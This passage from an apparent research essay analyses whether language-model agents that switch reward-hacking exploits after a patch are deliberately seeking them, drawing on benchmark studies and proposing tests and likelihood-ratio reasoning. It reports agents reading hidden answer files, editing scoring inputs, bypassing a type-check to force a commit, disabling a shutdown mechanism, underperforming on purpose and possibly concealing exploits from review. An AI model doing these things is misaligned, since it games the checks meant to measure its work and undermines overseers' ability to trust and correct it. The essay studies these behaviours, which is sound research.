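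This calls for caution, partly because the questions suggest to the model that a solution might pass the tests without working, and a model that can explain a hack when asked may not think about it while writing a program. Removing the three directions also led to fewer partly correct solutions and more ordinary failures, so the researchers do not claim to have isolated a mechanism specific to exploitation. They tested the reward change only on the 14-billion-parameter model. A 1.5-billion-parameter version hacked in 8 percent of cases after the same training, so a smaller model might have had few exploits to switch between.

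### Language models inside an evolutionary search

AlphaEvolve, in which a language model writes the variants for an evolutionary search, falls between plain search and a language-model agent. The search replaces one exploit with another by keeping different programs over many rounds, so the switch doesn't happen within a single attempt. It also isn't a training-time switch in the usual sense, because the language model doesn't change.

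The users described in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* often restarted their searches after changing something, as Krcah did. A new exploit could then come from a fresh search under a new score, without any program having to adapt to the loss of an old exploit.

The variants come from a different source, though. GenProg, the program-repair system, made its variants mechanically, with no information about what a test was for. A language model was trained on code and discussion of code, including some about ways to pass a test without solving the problem. The selection step is as blind as it was for Krcah, but it may be choosing among candidates that are already good at exploiting the score. A record of the winning programs cannot show how much of an exploit came from selection and how much from the model's proposals.

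The loophole experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that the model's proposals can account for much of the switching between exploits. Their model found more than half of the historical loopholes when the researchers sampled a large number of strategies from it, without training it further or giving it new patches to read. A fixed model can therefore produce many different exploits through repeated sampling, without reading about each patch and working out a way around it.

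### Repeated hacking within a run

There is less evidence about switches within a run. Most benchmarks count exploits, but few block one during an attempt and record what the agent does next.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) made exploits easy to count by planting them. They gave players of text-based games from the TextArena collection access to a simulated file system. In some games, a hidden file contains the solution, and the software records a hack whenever a player reads it. Other games have a bug in their code that the player can find and use. In two-player games, one file reveals the opponent's instructions and another lets a player insert text into what the opponent reads.

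In one experiment, Roth and colleagues had models play ten consecutive games of Wordle, in which the player has a limited number of guesses to find a word. The models remembered all earlier games in the run. Roth and colleagues ran GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 20 times each, with the hidden solution available in a file throughout. Two other models never read the file under these conditions.

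The first hack often came only after several games, including both wins and losses. Once a model had read the file, it almost always did so again in later games, which is why Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive". But there was only one exploit and nobody blocked it, so the experiment measured how often models repeat an exploit, not whether they switch to another.

Recurrence also has an ordinary explanation, which is that after finding the file once, the model has its location in memory and needs much less exploring in the next game. Differences between runs could also produce part of the pattern. Suppose a model never finds the file in 10 of its 20 runs, and has a 90 percent chance of reading it in each game of the other 10. The overall hack rate is 45 percent, but the rate after an earlier hack in the same run is 90 percent, even though no hack made the next one more likely.

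Their wider comparison of 12 models is more useful for studying substitution. On average, models read a hidden solution in 12.7 percent of runs and used a bug in 34.8 percent. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but used a bug in 28 percent of its runs, while Grok 4.1 Fast read a hidden solution in 56.3 percent and used a bug in 32 percent. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60 percent of its runs, which five of the other models never did. Removing the hidden solutions would therefore change Grok's behavior a lot but would not affect GPT-5.4's. These averages come from different sets of games, so they show that the models used several exploits, but not that any model switched from one to another.

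In a separate experiment, Roth and colleagues told models not to hack. This reduced hacking in all five models but did not eliminate it. An instruction can serve as a patch, but hacks that continue despite it show only that the patch was weak. They would count as substitution if the models had followed the instruction as worded and found something it did not cover.

### More than one exploit in a run

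Real benchmarks have weaknesses that nobody planted. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, collected 456 of more than 31,000 publicly available runs, from three sets of tasks for agents. Three annotators reviewed each run. They found hacking in 314 runs and divided it into 419 episodes. They counted repeated attempts through the same channel as one episode and started a new one only for an independent route.

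Of the 314 runs with hacking, 80 (about a quarter) had more than one episode, meaning that they involved at least two separate exploits. Those 80 runs contained 185 episodes, an average of 2.3 each. These runs are the best available evidence that a fixed model can use different exploits within one attempt. The proportion is not a base rate, because Zheng and colleagues selected the runs, and some of them come from tests in which people had asked the agent to look for exploits.

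A second exploit also doesn't necessarily replace the first. An agent might add one after the first has succeeded, or try two at once in case one fails. The count of 80 runs doesn't separate these possibilities from a switch after a block. The annotators recorded when each episode began and when it first succeeded, so someone could check whether the second episode in each of the 80 runs followed a failure of the first.

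A single episode can also involve several weaknesses in a row. An agent might gain control of a file that the scoring program trusts, then use it to report a false result. In 110 of the episodes, the exploit began with one weakness and reached the score through another. All the steps belong to one exploit, and the first step has not failed, although an observer may think the agent keeps changing its approach.

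One run that Zheng and colleagues describe looks rather like an in-run switch. The task was to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. The agent tried to edit stored files from an earlier build, but this could not affect the result because the scoring program rebuilt the project from scratch. The agent abandoned that approach, and the solution that earned full marks instead turned off part of the proof checker, using a setting that the agent was allowed to submit. It is unclear whether the agent gave up on the stored files because it saw that they would not help or because it had already found something easier.

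Agents in this collection usually did legitimate work first. The typical first attempt at an exploit came 60 percent of the way through a run, and the typical first success came at 76 percent. The first obstacle for many of these agents was therefore probably the task itself. An agent that turns to an exploit after failing to solve a problem has changed its method, but it has not replaced a blocked exploit.

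Zheng and colleagues also calculated which exploits standard precautions would have prevented. Running the scoring program in a separate environment would have protected 82 to 95 percent of the vulnerable tasks in each of four categories of weakness. None of the precautions helped with two other categories. In one, the scoring program treats an error as a pass, and in the other, its criteria are too weak to show that the task is done.

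The calculation assumes that a precaution would not have changed the agents' behavior in any other way. It counts the exploits that the precaution would have stopped but cannot count those that an agent might have used instead. The two categories of exploit that none of the precautions would stop are obvious sources of replacements, so a test with live agents might well find less protection than the calculation suggests.

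### Blocks that the agent never sees

Whether an agent can switch exploits during a run also depends on when it learns that an exploit has failed. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 very long programming tasks, with time limits of 2 to 10 hours. One task was to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for managing software across many computers, in a different programming language. The study tested 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each task, for a total of 1,300 runs. A language model then read the record of each run and rated how suspicious the run was.

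In 13.8 percent of runs, the agent appeared to begin an exploit. In 10.2 percent (132 runs), it submitted work containing a deliberate way around the tests. None of these submissions earned any reward, so they were only attempted exploits.

These agents had little opportunity to switch after a block. Most of the defenses check the submitted work just before or during scoring. For instance, one compares the build tools with their original versions, and another looks for answers copied from a reference program. If a check fails, the score becomes zero, but by then the agent has usually finished, so it isn't told that its exploit failed and can't try another. The 132 attempts therefore show that agents submit exploits and that the defenses stop them, but not what the agents would have done next.

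Restrictions on internet access do apply during a run, but they cannot be the general explanation for why agents turned to files on their own machine instead of looking up a solution online. Desai and colleagues found that all the exploit attempts used only the local machine. Six of the 20 tasks had no internet access, but attempts occurred on 15 tasks, so at least nine of the tasks with attempts allowed it.

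In about 47 other runs, the agent investigated or drafted an exploit but did not submit it. Some of these agents may have met an obstacle and tried a second exploit, while others may have returned to honest work. The published categories combine these two cases. Desai and colleagues also point out that the scoring program cannot distinguish an attempt that the agent later reversed from an honest failure.

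They describe one change of method in more detail. GPT-5.5 was writing a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. Around step 513, it stopped adding features and began producing the outputs that the visible tests expected. A scan caught this when the run was scored. The agent went from honest work to an attempted exploit, as in many of the runs that Zheng and colleagues examined, so it had no earlier exploit to replace.

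GPT-5.5 submitted an exploit in 26 percent of its 200 runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 0.5 percent of its 200. Exploit attempts used between 5 and 45 percent as many tokens, the small units of text that models process, as honest runs on the same task. This fits the general point that a search often reaches an exploit before an honest solution, but the gap between the two models shows that ease alone does not determine what an agent does.

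Before releasing the tasks, Desai and colleagues asked agents to find ways to cheat, patched the tasks and tested them again, removing 12 exploits in all. The 1,300 runs therefore began with the most obvious exploits blocked, and no replacement is known to have worked. This is encouraging, but the audit could only find exploits that left a trace. An exploit that both the scoring program and the model reading the records missed would have counted as an honest success.

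### Closing a route before the run begins

A designer can also patch a task and give it to the same model again. The model has had no further training and no memory of the earlier attempt, so it cannot be reacting to the patch. If it uses a different exploit, this is the same kind of substitution that Krcah's second set of experiments produced.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, made this comparison with 13 models on tasks such as processing data, searching logs and speeding up programs. In the ordinary version, some of the files used for scoring lay near the agent's own files, as they do in many public benchmarks. The models used an exploit in 6.5 percent of cases. Thaman then tried four defenses separately and together:

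| Defense | Cases with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random changes to file names or intermediate results | 5.2% |
| Checks on each step of the work | 4.4% |
| Removal of files the task does not require | 4.1% |
| Scoring outside the agent's environment, with strict checks on its output | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The models solved almost exactly as many tasks with all four defenses as with none, 82.8 percent against 83.2.

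These figures combine all kinds of exploit, so they don't directly show whether a model that lost one kind used another. They do rule out that every model that lost an exploit found a replacement, because each defense on its own removed between a fifth and two fifths of the exploits. If they all had, each defense on its own would have left the rate near 6.5 percent, and only the combination would have reduced it. The four separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, well above the 5.7 from the combination, which suggests that more than one defense would have stopped some of the exploits.

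Some substitution could still have taken place. If each of the four defenses had removed the same proportion of exploits whether or not the others were present, about 1.3 percent of cases would still have had an exploit. The actual figure was 0.8 percent. Substitution could explain the difference, because it would make each defense look weaker alone than in combination. With numbers this small, chance or interactions between the defenses could also explain it.

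In the one case where Thaman follows an agent across a patch, the agent did not switch to another exploit. OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log for certain identification codes, which takes about eight steps to do honestly. It found a file meant for the scoring program that already listed the codes and copied them in two steps. When Thaman removed access to the file, the same agent solved the task honestly. This single example shows that the next-easiest solution can be the one the designer wanted.

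Thaman also made the honest solutions harder to reach without changing the exploits. The harder versions had more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks, and a typical honest solution needed 23 actions instead of 12. All 13 models used exploits more often. The rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3 and from 0 to 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the second increase is too small to be reliable by itself. Simple search would produce the same pattern, since making the honest solution rarer raises the chance of reaching an exploit first. A patch that removes one exploit could therefore encourage another if it also makes the task harder.

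ImpossibleBench, a benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), consists of programming tasks with tests that no correct solution can pass. As Thaman explains, any solution that does pass must use an exploit. This is the reverse of a patch, which blocks an exploit and leaves the honest solution available. A model that keeps trying until it passes will end with an exploit, and the only honest alternative is to fail. The benchmark can measure how readily a model cheats when nothing else works, but a model that cheats there has not replaced one exploit with another.

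Thaman's results also bear on where a fixed model's exploits come from. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same design and initial training on text. Developers then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. V3 used an exploit in 0.6 percent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent, with a similar gap in all four groups of tasks. The two models' later training differs in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the gap. But we would expect such a gap if training had already selected some of the exploits that a model later uses in a run.

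A switch within a run could then resemble the recovery of Cully's robot, where the agent moves to another behavior from a set that earlier selection had built up. That set may be hard to detect before the switch. After 80 steps of correct reward, the model that Beigi and colleagues trained hacked in only 3 percent of its solutions, but when they showed it hacks, it could still explain how most of them worked.

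## Tests that separate a sought exploit from one found by search

A language-model agent that switches exploits during a run has done something none of Krcah's creatures could do, but the switch alone doesn't show that it sought the second exploit. The agent may only have moved from one trained habit to another. A useful test would distinguish an agent looking for a way around the task from a system repeating what selection had favored.

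### What intent would add

William James described the difference in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly straight to a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they stick to the card. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if a wall blocks him, he climbs it or finds another route. Unlike the filings, which have only one path, Romeo keeps the same goal and changes his path as often as he needs to.

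William James contrasted iron filings, which stay pressed against a card placed between them and a magnet, with Romeo, who finds a way around a wall to reach Juliet. One of Krcah's creatures is like the filings, since it kicks and topples in the same way whether or not this still earns a high score. His breeding program is more like Romeo, because it found another path to a high score after he blocked the first.

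*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes this contrast formal by defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90 percent of the time and otherwise in the left-hand one, and ice on the floor makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70 percent of the time, and going left 30 percent. If the experimenters instead put the cheese on the left most of the time and the mouse learns of this, it should start going left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider.

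Whether something meets the definition depends on what one counts as the system. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would behave as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Likewise, they count the reinforcement-learning training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer adapts.

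By this definition, the process that trained the Road Runner agent was itself an agent, although nothing in it represented what the researchers wanted. The definition covers systems that respond to consequences, including plain search. A language model is harder to classify because its network is as fixed as any finished policy, but its context can include information about changed consequences, and it may then act differently in the same run.

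The standard in model forensics is narrower, because it also requires the system to know that its action violates the user's intent. Krcah's breeding program can't meet this requirement. A sought exploit falls between the two standards, because the agent doesn't have to think anyone would object.

### Switching without training or practice

The table lists six possible tests, with the older system that comes closest to passing each.

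| Possible sign of intent | Closest older system | Does it show the sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Switches with no further training | Cully's damaged robot | Yes, using gaits evolved beforehand |
| Switches on the first try | A population that already contains the second exploit | Almost |
| Drops the exploit when it stops paying | Road Runner agent | Only through further training |
| Exploits more as the honest route gets harder | Any plain search | Yes, when it searches again |
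| Says in the third person that the exploit is wrong | None | No |
| Hides the exploit | Ofria's organisms | They appear to |

An agent that switches exploits without further training may still be drawing on a stock of habits like the one Cully's robot had. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models exploited flaws in tasks they hadn't been specifically trained on, earning high visible rewards while doing poorly on hidden safety objectives. But the models had been through a great deal of other training, which could have supplied the habits.

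Plain search is less likely to switch exploits on the first try. In the earlier model with invented rates, the two exploits left after the designer blocked A made up 4 of every thousand candidates, so a fresh search would find one on its first try only 0.4 percent of the time. However, a language model doesn't draw its candidates from such a pool. If it already uses exploit B in 30 percent of unpatched runs, it will often use B immediately after a patch without having reacted to the patch.

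A first-try switch to a second exploit is more informative when that exploit depends on a detail of the patch. The agent could not have learned that detail beforehand, so it must have used what it had just read. This would be evidence that the agent reasoned about the block, though it might still have believed that the new method was allowed.

### Taking away the payoff

If an agent uses an exploit to get a higher score, it should stop when the exploit no longer raises the score. Researchers could test this by leaving the exploit working but telling the agent that nobody will count the result. An agent that uses the exploit out of habit should continue, as a somersaulting creature would if Krcah switched off the scoring.

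Plain search passes this test if training continues. The model that Beigi and colleagues trained almost stopped hacking within 20 steps of training on a correct reward. A fixed game-playing policy could also pass if the agent had trained with both rewarded and unrewarded exploits and could see a cue that distinguished them. The test means little unless the cue that the exploit no longer earns reward takes a form that the agent's training did not cover.

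Even then, a pass shows only that the agent responds to the payoff, not that it recognizes that the exploit is unwanted. A failure can also mislead. The Pong agent kept trying to enter a forbidden zone, even though this earned it nothing, because its network had partly forgotten the penalty.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* warns that an agent's apparently safe behavior can result from misunderstanding the situation. Researchers who see an agent drop an exploit therefore need to check whether it understood what had changed.

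### A blocked commit

A case in *Model Incrimination* comes close to the forensic thought experiment about a filter. The researchers gave Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, a simple job in a code library. It had to install an automatic check for type errors (mismatches between kinds of data), add a small marker file and commit the change to the project's history. But the library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. The model could either fix them all or violate its instructions by getting the commit through some other way.

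Kimi worked around the check in 13 percent of runs. Its reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and sometimes arguments that its own approach was more proper than the user's. The researchers tested the hypothesis that Kimi was lazy. A lazy model should take the shortcut less often when there are fewer errors to fix, and the rate fell smoothly as they reduced the number of errors.

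That result fits laziness, but it also fits plain search, which finds exploits more often when honest solutions are rare. Other benchmarks show the same pattern. Roth and colleagues made three games harder in five steps, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi. Hacking rose with difficulty for most models and games. The models were not being trained during the games, but earlier training could have taught them to use exploits on hard tasks, where exploits earn the most extra reward. A rise in hacking with difficulty is therefore weak evidence about intent.

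The second prediction was more useful. If Kimi had mistakenly thought it was supposed to leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have said so when asked what another agent ought to do. It never did, so it probably didn't misunderstand the task. Evolved creatures can't be tested this way because they can't answer questions.

### Knowing that a method is invalid

The largest set of evidence about whether agents recognize their own exploits comes from Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*. They gave seven agents tables of data and asked them to predict one column from the others. The agents could see their scores on a public test set, and the researchers later scored the solutions on new data that the agents had never seen. Each of the three tasks contained a shortcut that helped only on the public set:

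- In one, rows from the same source, such as a user or device, appeared in both the training data and the test. An agent could look up each source's past values and average them.
- In another, every test row had near-copies in the training data with exactly the same answer.
- In the last, the answers were coin flips, so any score well above 50 percent came from fitting the public answers.

Two language models judged each run, and on average they classified 57.1 percent of runs as hacking. Both classified 681 runs as hacking. A third model read what the agents had written and found that in 404 of those 681 runs (59 percent), the agent named the shortcut or questioned the validity of its method.

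In 291 of these 404 runs, the agent described the shortcut as a successful strategy, and in the other 113 it questioned whether the method was valid. The agents in the larger group may not have seen anything wrong. Agents were ordinarily instructed to get the lowest error and not to use the test answers, but the instructions did not cover sources that appeared in both sets. Looking up a source's past values is sensible if the same users or devices will appear again, and many human analysts would do it.

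Prasad and colleagues also ran the tasks with a warning that removes much of this doubt. It said that duplication and overlapping sources were invalid, and told agents to report the problem and not keep a solution that depended on them. The hacking rate fell only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the reduction, with its rate falling from 62.2 to 37.8 percent, while four of the other agents showed no significant change.

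The researchers then matched runs on the same data with and without the warning. In 282 of 552 pairs, the agent hacked both times, and 238 of these had usable descriptions from both runs. With the warning, the share of descriptions that presented the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5 to 36.6 percent, and the share that questioned its validity rose from 9.7 to 26.5 percent. The warning often changed how the agent described its solution without changing the solution itself.

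That 26.5 percent is the closest this evidence comes to showing an agent using a method it knows is unwanted. The agents had a clear rule, wrote that their method was invalid or at least questionable, and submitted it. But they were also following the part of the rule that told them to report problems, and the labels don't show whether they doubted the method before choosing it or only when they wrote it up. Gemini 3 Flash assigned the labels and was also one of the seven agents.

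Models don't always exploit the flaws they know about. When Beigi and colleagues measured how well several models could explain a hack, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored highest, at 0.82, but it hacked in 48 percent of cases, less than the other models trained to follow instructions. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training partly suppressed the behavior. An agent that can explain an exploit could therefore have sought it, but showing that it did requires evidence that the knowledge influenced its choice.

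### Hiding the exploit

Concealment is weaker evidence of intent than it seems. An agent that knows it is doing something unwanted has a reason to conceal it, but any check that affects which candidates survive can produce the same appearance. Ofria's organisms, for example, appeared to hide their fast replication from his test without knowing anything about him.

A better test would use a kind of inspection that the agent has never trained under. If the agent conceals an exploit the first time it learns about the inspection, selection by that inspection can't have caused the concealment. General training might still have taught it to keep embarrassing details out of its reports, so researchers would also need to check whether it leaves out more when it has an exploit to hide.

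The forensic researchers let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. Only a broad review would catch the shortcut. If Kimi was covering up, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after taking the shortcut than after fixing all the errors, but it did not. The researchers concluded that Kimi was genuinely lazy but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment.

The paper interprets this negative result cautiously, since Kimi might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice of reviews, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to cover it up. An agent also has no reason to hide a shortcut if it thinks the shortcut is harmless or doesn't expect anyone to object. The BaitBench agents that described their own methods as invalid were open about them, yet they come closer to the forensic standard than Kimi does.

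### The argument from repetition

In discussing intent, Roth and colleagues compare an agent to a child who has learned the rules of the Tower of Hanoi but occasionally puts a large disk on a smaller one. One such move could be a mistake. But their models almost always hacked again after hacking once, which they argue is hard to attribute to chance and points to deliberate exploitation. In some reasoning traces, models also acknowledged the rules of the game before hacking and dismissed legitimate alternatives.

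Repetition is evidence against chance, since a model that opened a file by accident and had no use for its contents would probably not open it in nearly every later game. But deliberate exploitation is not the only other explanation. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more frequent, so it usually produces a policy that repeats them. The Road Runner agent repeatedly got itself killed, and a somersaulting creature will somersault in every run.

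A language model can also repeat a behavior because of what is in its context, as when the Wordle players remembered where the answer was. It may even continue a pattern just because it sees the pattern in its own history. Aditya and Gerson studied the motives of several open models and found that DeepSeek R1 deceived in one case because it was staying consistent with its earlier behavior. The researchers had written that earlier behavior, so the model was repeating something it had never chosen to do. They did not see this in the other models, so it can't be assumed to explain the Wordle results.

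Moving the file between games could separate the two explanations. A model that is only repeating an earlier action should go back to the old location and then return to playing, while a model that is seeking the answer should look for the file elsewhere or try another exploit. Researchers could also add a record of another player's hack to the model's memory. If the model then hacks as often as it does after its own first hack, its later hacks don't depend on having made the first one itself.

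Even a deliberate hack would not show that the model knew its action was unwanted. The Wordle instructions did not forbid reading other files, an ambiguity Roth and colleagues left on purpose because real tasks often have it too. They acknowledge that it is not always possible to tell whether a hack is intentional, since an agent may open a file out of curiosity and a weaker one may trigger a bug without noticing.

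### Confusion and unclear instructions

In several cases, alarming behavior disappeared when researchers made the instructions clearer. Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined a case of apparent self-preservation, in which models solving math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when told to allow it. The instructions had not made clear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more, and the models stopped interfering once told that the shutdown instruction had priority.

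A case studied by Singh looks more like a switch after a block. Gemini 3 Pro had explicit instructions to use only one tool. When that tool stopped working properly, the model broke the rule and used something else, which could easily be mistaken for determined circumvention. The model no longer did this after Singh added instructions about what to do if the tool failed. It had followed the rule while it could still finish the task that way, and the original instructions didn't say whether the rule or the task took priority when they conflicted.

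Other explanations involve how the model understood its situation. In a test of whether models would deliberately underperform, DeepSeek R1 often read a document about the consequences of scoring too well as an instruction to score badly. Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated its environments as puzzles to solve by unconventional means, or as simulations in which nothing mattered. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated at puzzle games and was very hard to stop with instructions, but most of the cheating disappeared when researchers had it play against a human.

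An exploit may also result from poor judgment. Researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to write a prompt that would improve another model's general mathematical ability, and it often copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when the software made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The researchers concluded that it had not been trying to cheat.

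The same remedy did not work in BaitBench. In a small pilot on a different task, an instruction to log experiments had reduced cheating from two of three runs to none of three. In the main study, Prasad and colleagues had agents label each experiment as valid, invalid or unsure, and told them never to keep one they had marked invalid. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, the hacking rate was 56.3 percent with these labels and 55.6 percent without. Careless judgment is therefore a poor explanation for most of the BaitBench hacks, though the comparison covered only about 70 runs in each group.

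If a behavior disappears after a rule is clarified, ambiguity probably caused it, but intent is still possible because an agent that was using the ambiguity as an excuse might also stop. An exploit that continues after the clarification is more informative. Confusion is a much less plausible explanation when the agent has a clear rule, shows that it understands the rule, and has an honest way to do the task.

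### Changing one condition at a time

Most of these investigations changed a single detail of a single case. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) made such changes on a large scale in *Propensity Inference*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute. They built 11 environments in which a model could act against its users' wishes, for example by suppressing a message that recommended replacing the model. They varied 12 conditions at random across 23 models and collected more than 600,000 samples.

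Six of the conditions were "strategic," meaning they should matter to a system pursuing its own goals. They included whether the model's goals conflicted with the humans' goals, whether anyone would review its actions, and whether the unwanted action would work. The other six included the date, irrelevant extra text, and instructions to avoid actions humans would disapprove of.

The researchers measured each condition by its effect on the odds of an unwanted action, using the formula

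P(unwanted action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁ − … − c₁₂))

Here *b* sets the starting rate for a model in an environment, and each *c* is the contribution of one condition. On this scale, a rise from 1 to 2 percent is about as large as a rise from 33 to 50 percent, because both roughly double the odds. The BaitBench warning cut GPT-5.4's odds of hacking by a factor of 2.7, but it cut the odds for all seven agents together by a factor of only about 1.3.

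Strategic and non-strategic conditions were about equally important. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, reports that strategic conditions explained 30 to 70 percent of the changes in behavior for many of the models. Giving a model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with the humans' goals, multiplied the odds of unwanted action by roughly 1.5. Instructions about avoiding misbehavior or consulting humans also had large effects. The two conditions closest to the payoff and hiding tests above, whether the action would work and whether anyone would review it, were not among the four most influential.

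UK AISI takes the results as evidence that some earlier alarming cases partly reflect genuine misalignment, but notes that different conditions could have given a different split. The reason for an effect is also still uncertain. A goal conflict might lead a model to delete a message because the model is pursuing its own goal, or because the conflict draws its attention to the chance to delete.

None of the 11 environments involved a patched exploit, but the method would work well for one. Järviniemi and colleagues explain why changes in a rate are more useful than the rate itself. If researchers keep adjusting a scenario until a model resists shutdown, they may have found a drive for self-preservation, or only shown that a carefully built scenario can get a model to do almost anything. Varying whether the model is under threat helps distinguish these two possibilities.

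Järviniemi and colleagues also describe an error that could easily affect studies of exploit substitution. Suppose researchers adjust a patched task until agents start switching exploits, then remove one feature of the task and see less switching. Some of that drop would happen whichever feature they removed, because they had selected the original version for its unusually high rate of switching. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing their adjustments on randomly chosen combinations of conditions and randomly chosen models.

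### How far to trust stated reasons

Unlike the older systems, language models write out reasons for what they do. *Model Incrimination* treats this reasoning as a good source of hypotheses but not always a faithful account, and checks it by changing the environment. Using this approach, the paper concludes that reward hacking is strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones. If that holds up, plain search is a less suitable baseline for the strongest models. But a model can use an exploit strategically without believing that the user would reject it.

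Aditya and Gerson describe a case in which a model's stated reasons didn't match the causes of its behavior. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors for a company whose files revealed that its main client was using its product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model disclosed the problem in the email in 65 percent of runs. When explaining itself, it endorsed many motives at once, including legal duty and protecting investors. Removing the ethical content from the files reduced disclosure to 35 percent. This was about three times the effect of any other single change, but ethics was not the reason the model gave most often.

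The disclosure rate also depended on who would receive the email. It was 88 percent for the company's board, 29 percent for a reporter and 11 percent for landlords. A model driven only by ethics would presumably have told the reporter more often.

Changes to a prompt can mislead too. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect at first and seemed to matter only after the researchers had removed several stronger influences, so someone who tested that detail alone would have dismissed it. An edit may also have unintended effects, such as changing how realistic the scenario seems.

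Reading a model's internal activations doesn't yet solve the problem. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to find unexpected behaviors and measure how edits to the prompt changed them. They then asked other agents to predict the effects of those edits. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that had only the transcript. The tools usually described both the behavior and the feature of the prompt that might have caused it, but almost never the connection between them.

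Most of those behaviors were simple, such as coding mistakes, and the tools might work better on deliberate cheating. But Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive. They add that researchers often take these readings after the model has acted, and that a representation of past deception may be quite different from an intent to deceive.

The most direct check on exploit substitution is to edit the run where the agent switches exploits. Suppose an agent writes that its first exploit has failed and that it will look for another way past the tests. Researchers could restart the run many times from just before that sentence, with and without the error message reporting the failure. If the agent turns to the second exploit equally often without the message, the failure it cited did not cause the switch.

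## How much a switch of exploits should change one's mind

Researchers can restart a run many times to find out what caused a switch, but an observer often has only a report that the switch happened. The weight it deserves depends on how much more often agents switch when they seek exploits than when they don't. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of a switch if the agent sought the second exploit, divided by the probability of a switch if it did not. Bayes's rule then gives

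odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose an observer starts out 10 percent confident that the agent sought the exploit, or odds of 1 to 9. A likelihood ratio of 9 would make the odds even, and a ratio of 1 would leave them unchanged. A low starting figure is reasonable. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, careful observers can be expected to start out skeptical because so many alarming behaviors have turned out to have benign explanations.

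### Three worked cases

All the inputs in this table are illustrative.

| Observation | Explanation without seeking | Chance of a switch if sought | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-time switch | Plain search | 0.9 | 0.67 | 1.3 | 13% |
| In-run switch | Blind trial and error | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | 57% |
| In-run switch | Trained habit of trying another route after an error | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 14% |

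The 0.67 comes from the earlier model of search with invented rates, in which two thirds of searches found another exploit after the designer blocked the easiest one. The 0.05 can also come from that model, since a blind search that made 13 attempts with the easiest exploit blocked would end at another exploit about 5 percent of the time. The other figures are guesses.

A switch of exploits during training is very weak evidence of intent. Evolved programs and reinforcement-learning agents show that plain search often replaces blocked exploits, so one more replacement raises an observer's confidence in intent by only three percentage points. These older cases hardly affect the comparison between intent and blind trial and error when an agent switches after a handful of trials, because the older systems usually needed a great many and rarely switched that quickly. To judge whether a switch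 reflects a trained habit, one needs to know how often a language model tries another route after any error, and evolved programs can't provide that figure.

An observer usually doesn't know which innocent explanation applies. If blind trial and error and trained habit each start at 45 percent, an in-run switch raises the probability that the agent sought the exploit from 10 to 23 percent. Trained habit rises to 69 percent, and blind trial and error falls to 9. The switch is good evidence against blind trial and error, but most of the probability shifts to trained habit.

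A failure to switch can be more informative than a switch. In the training-time case, an agent that seeks exploits fails to find another 10 percent of the time, while plain search fails 33 percent of the time. An observer who was 10 percent confident that the agent seeks exploits would drop to about 3 percent after seeing no switch.

Repeated switches add up as evidence only if they are independent. Six independent in-run switches, at a ratio of 1.5 each, would raise the observer's estimate above 50 percent. But if some agents always reroute out of habit, a second switch shows only that this agent is one of them, which the first switch already showed.

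### Whether the older cases defeat the inference

One could argue that a switch is worthless as evidence because evolved programs and game-playing agents replaced blocked exploits without intending anything, so we should expect a replacement from any optimizing system. The new behavior doesn't have to be useful. Arbital describes a hypothetical early chess program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If the programmers forbid this, the program may well throw its queen onto the left edge for the same reason.

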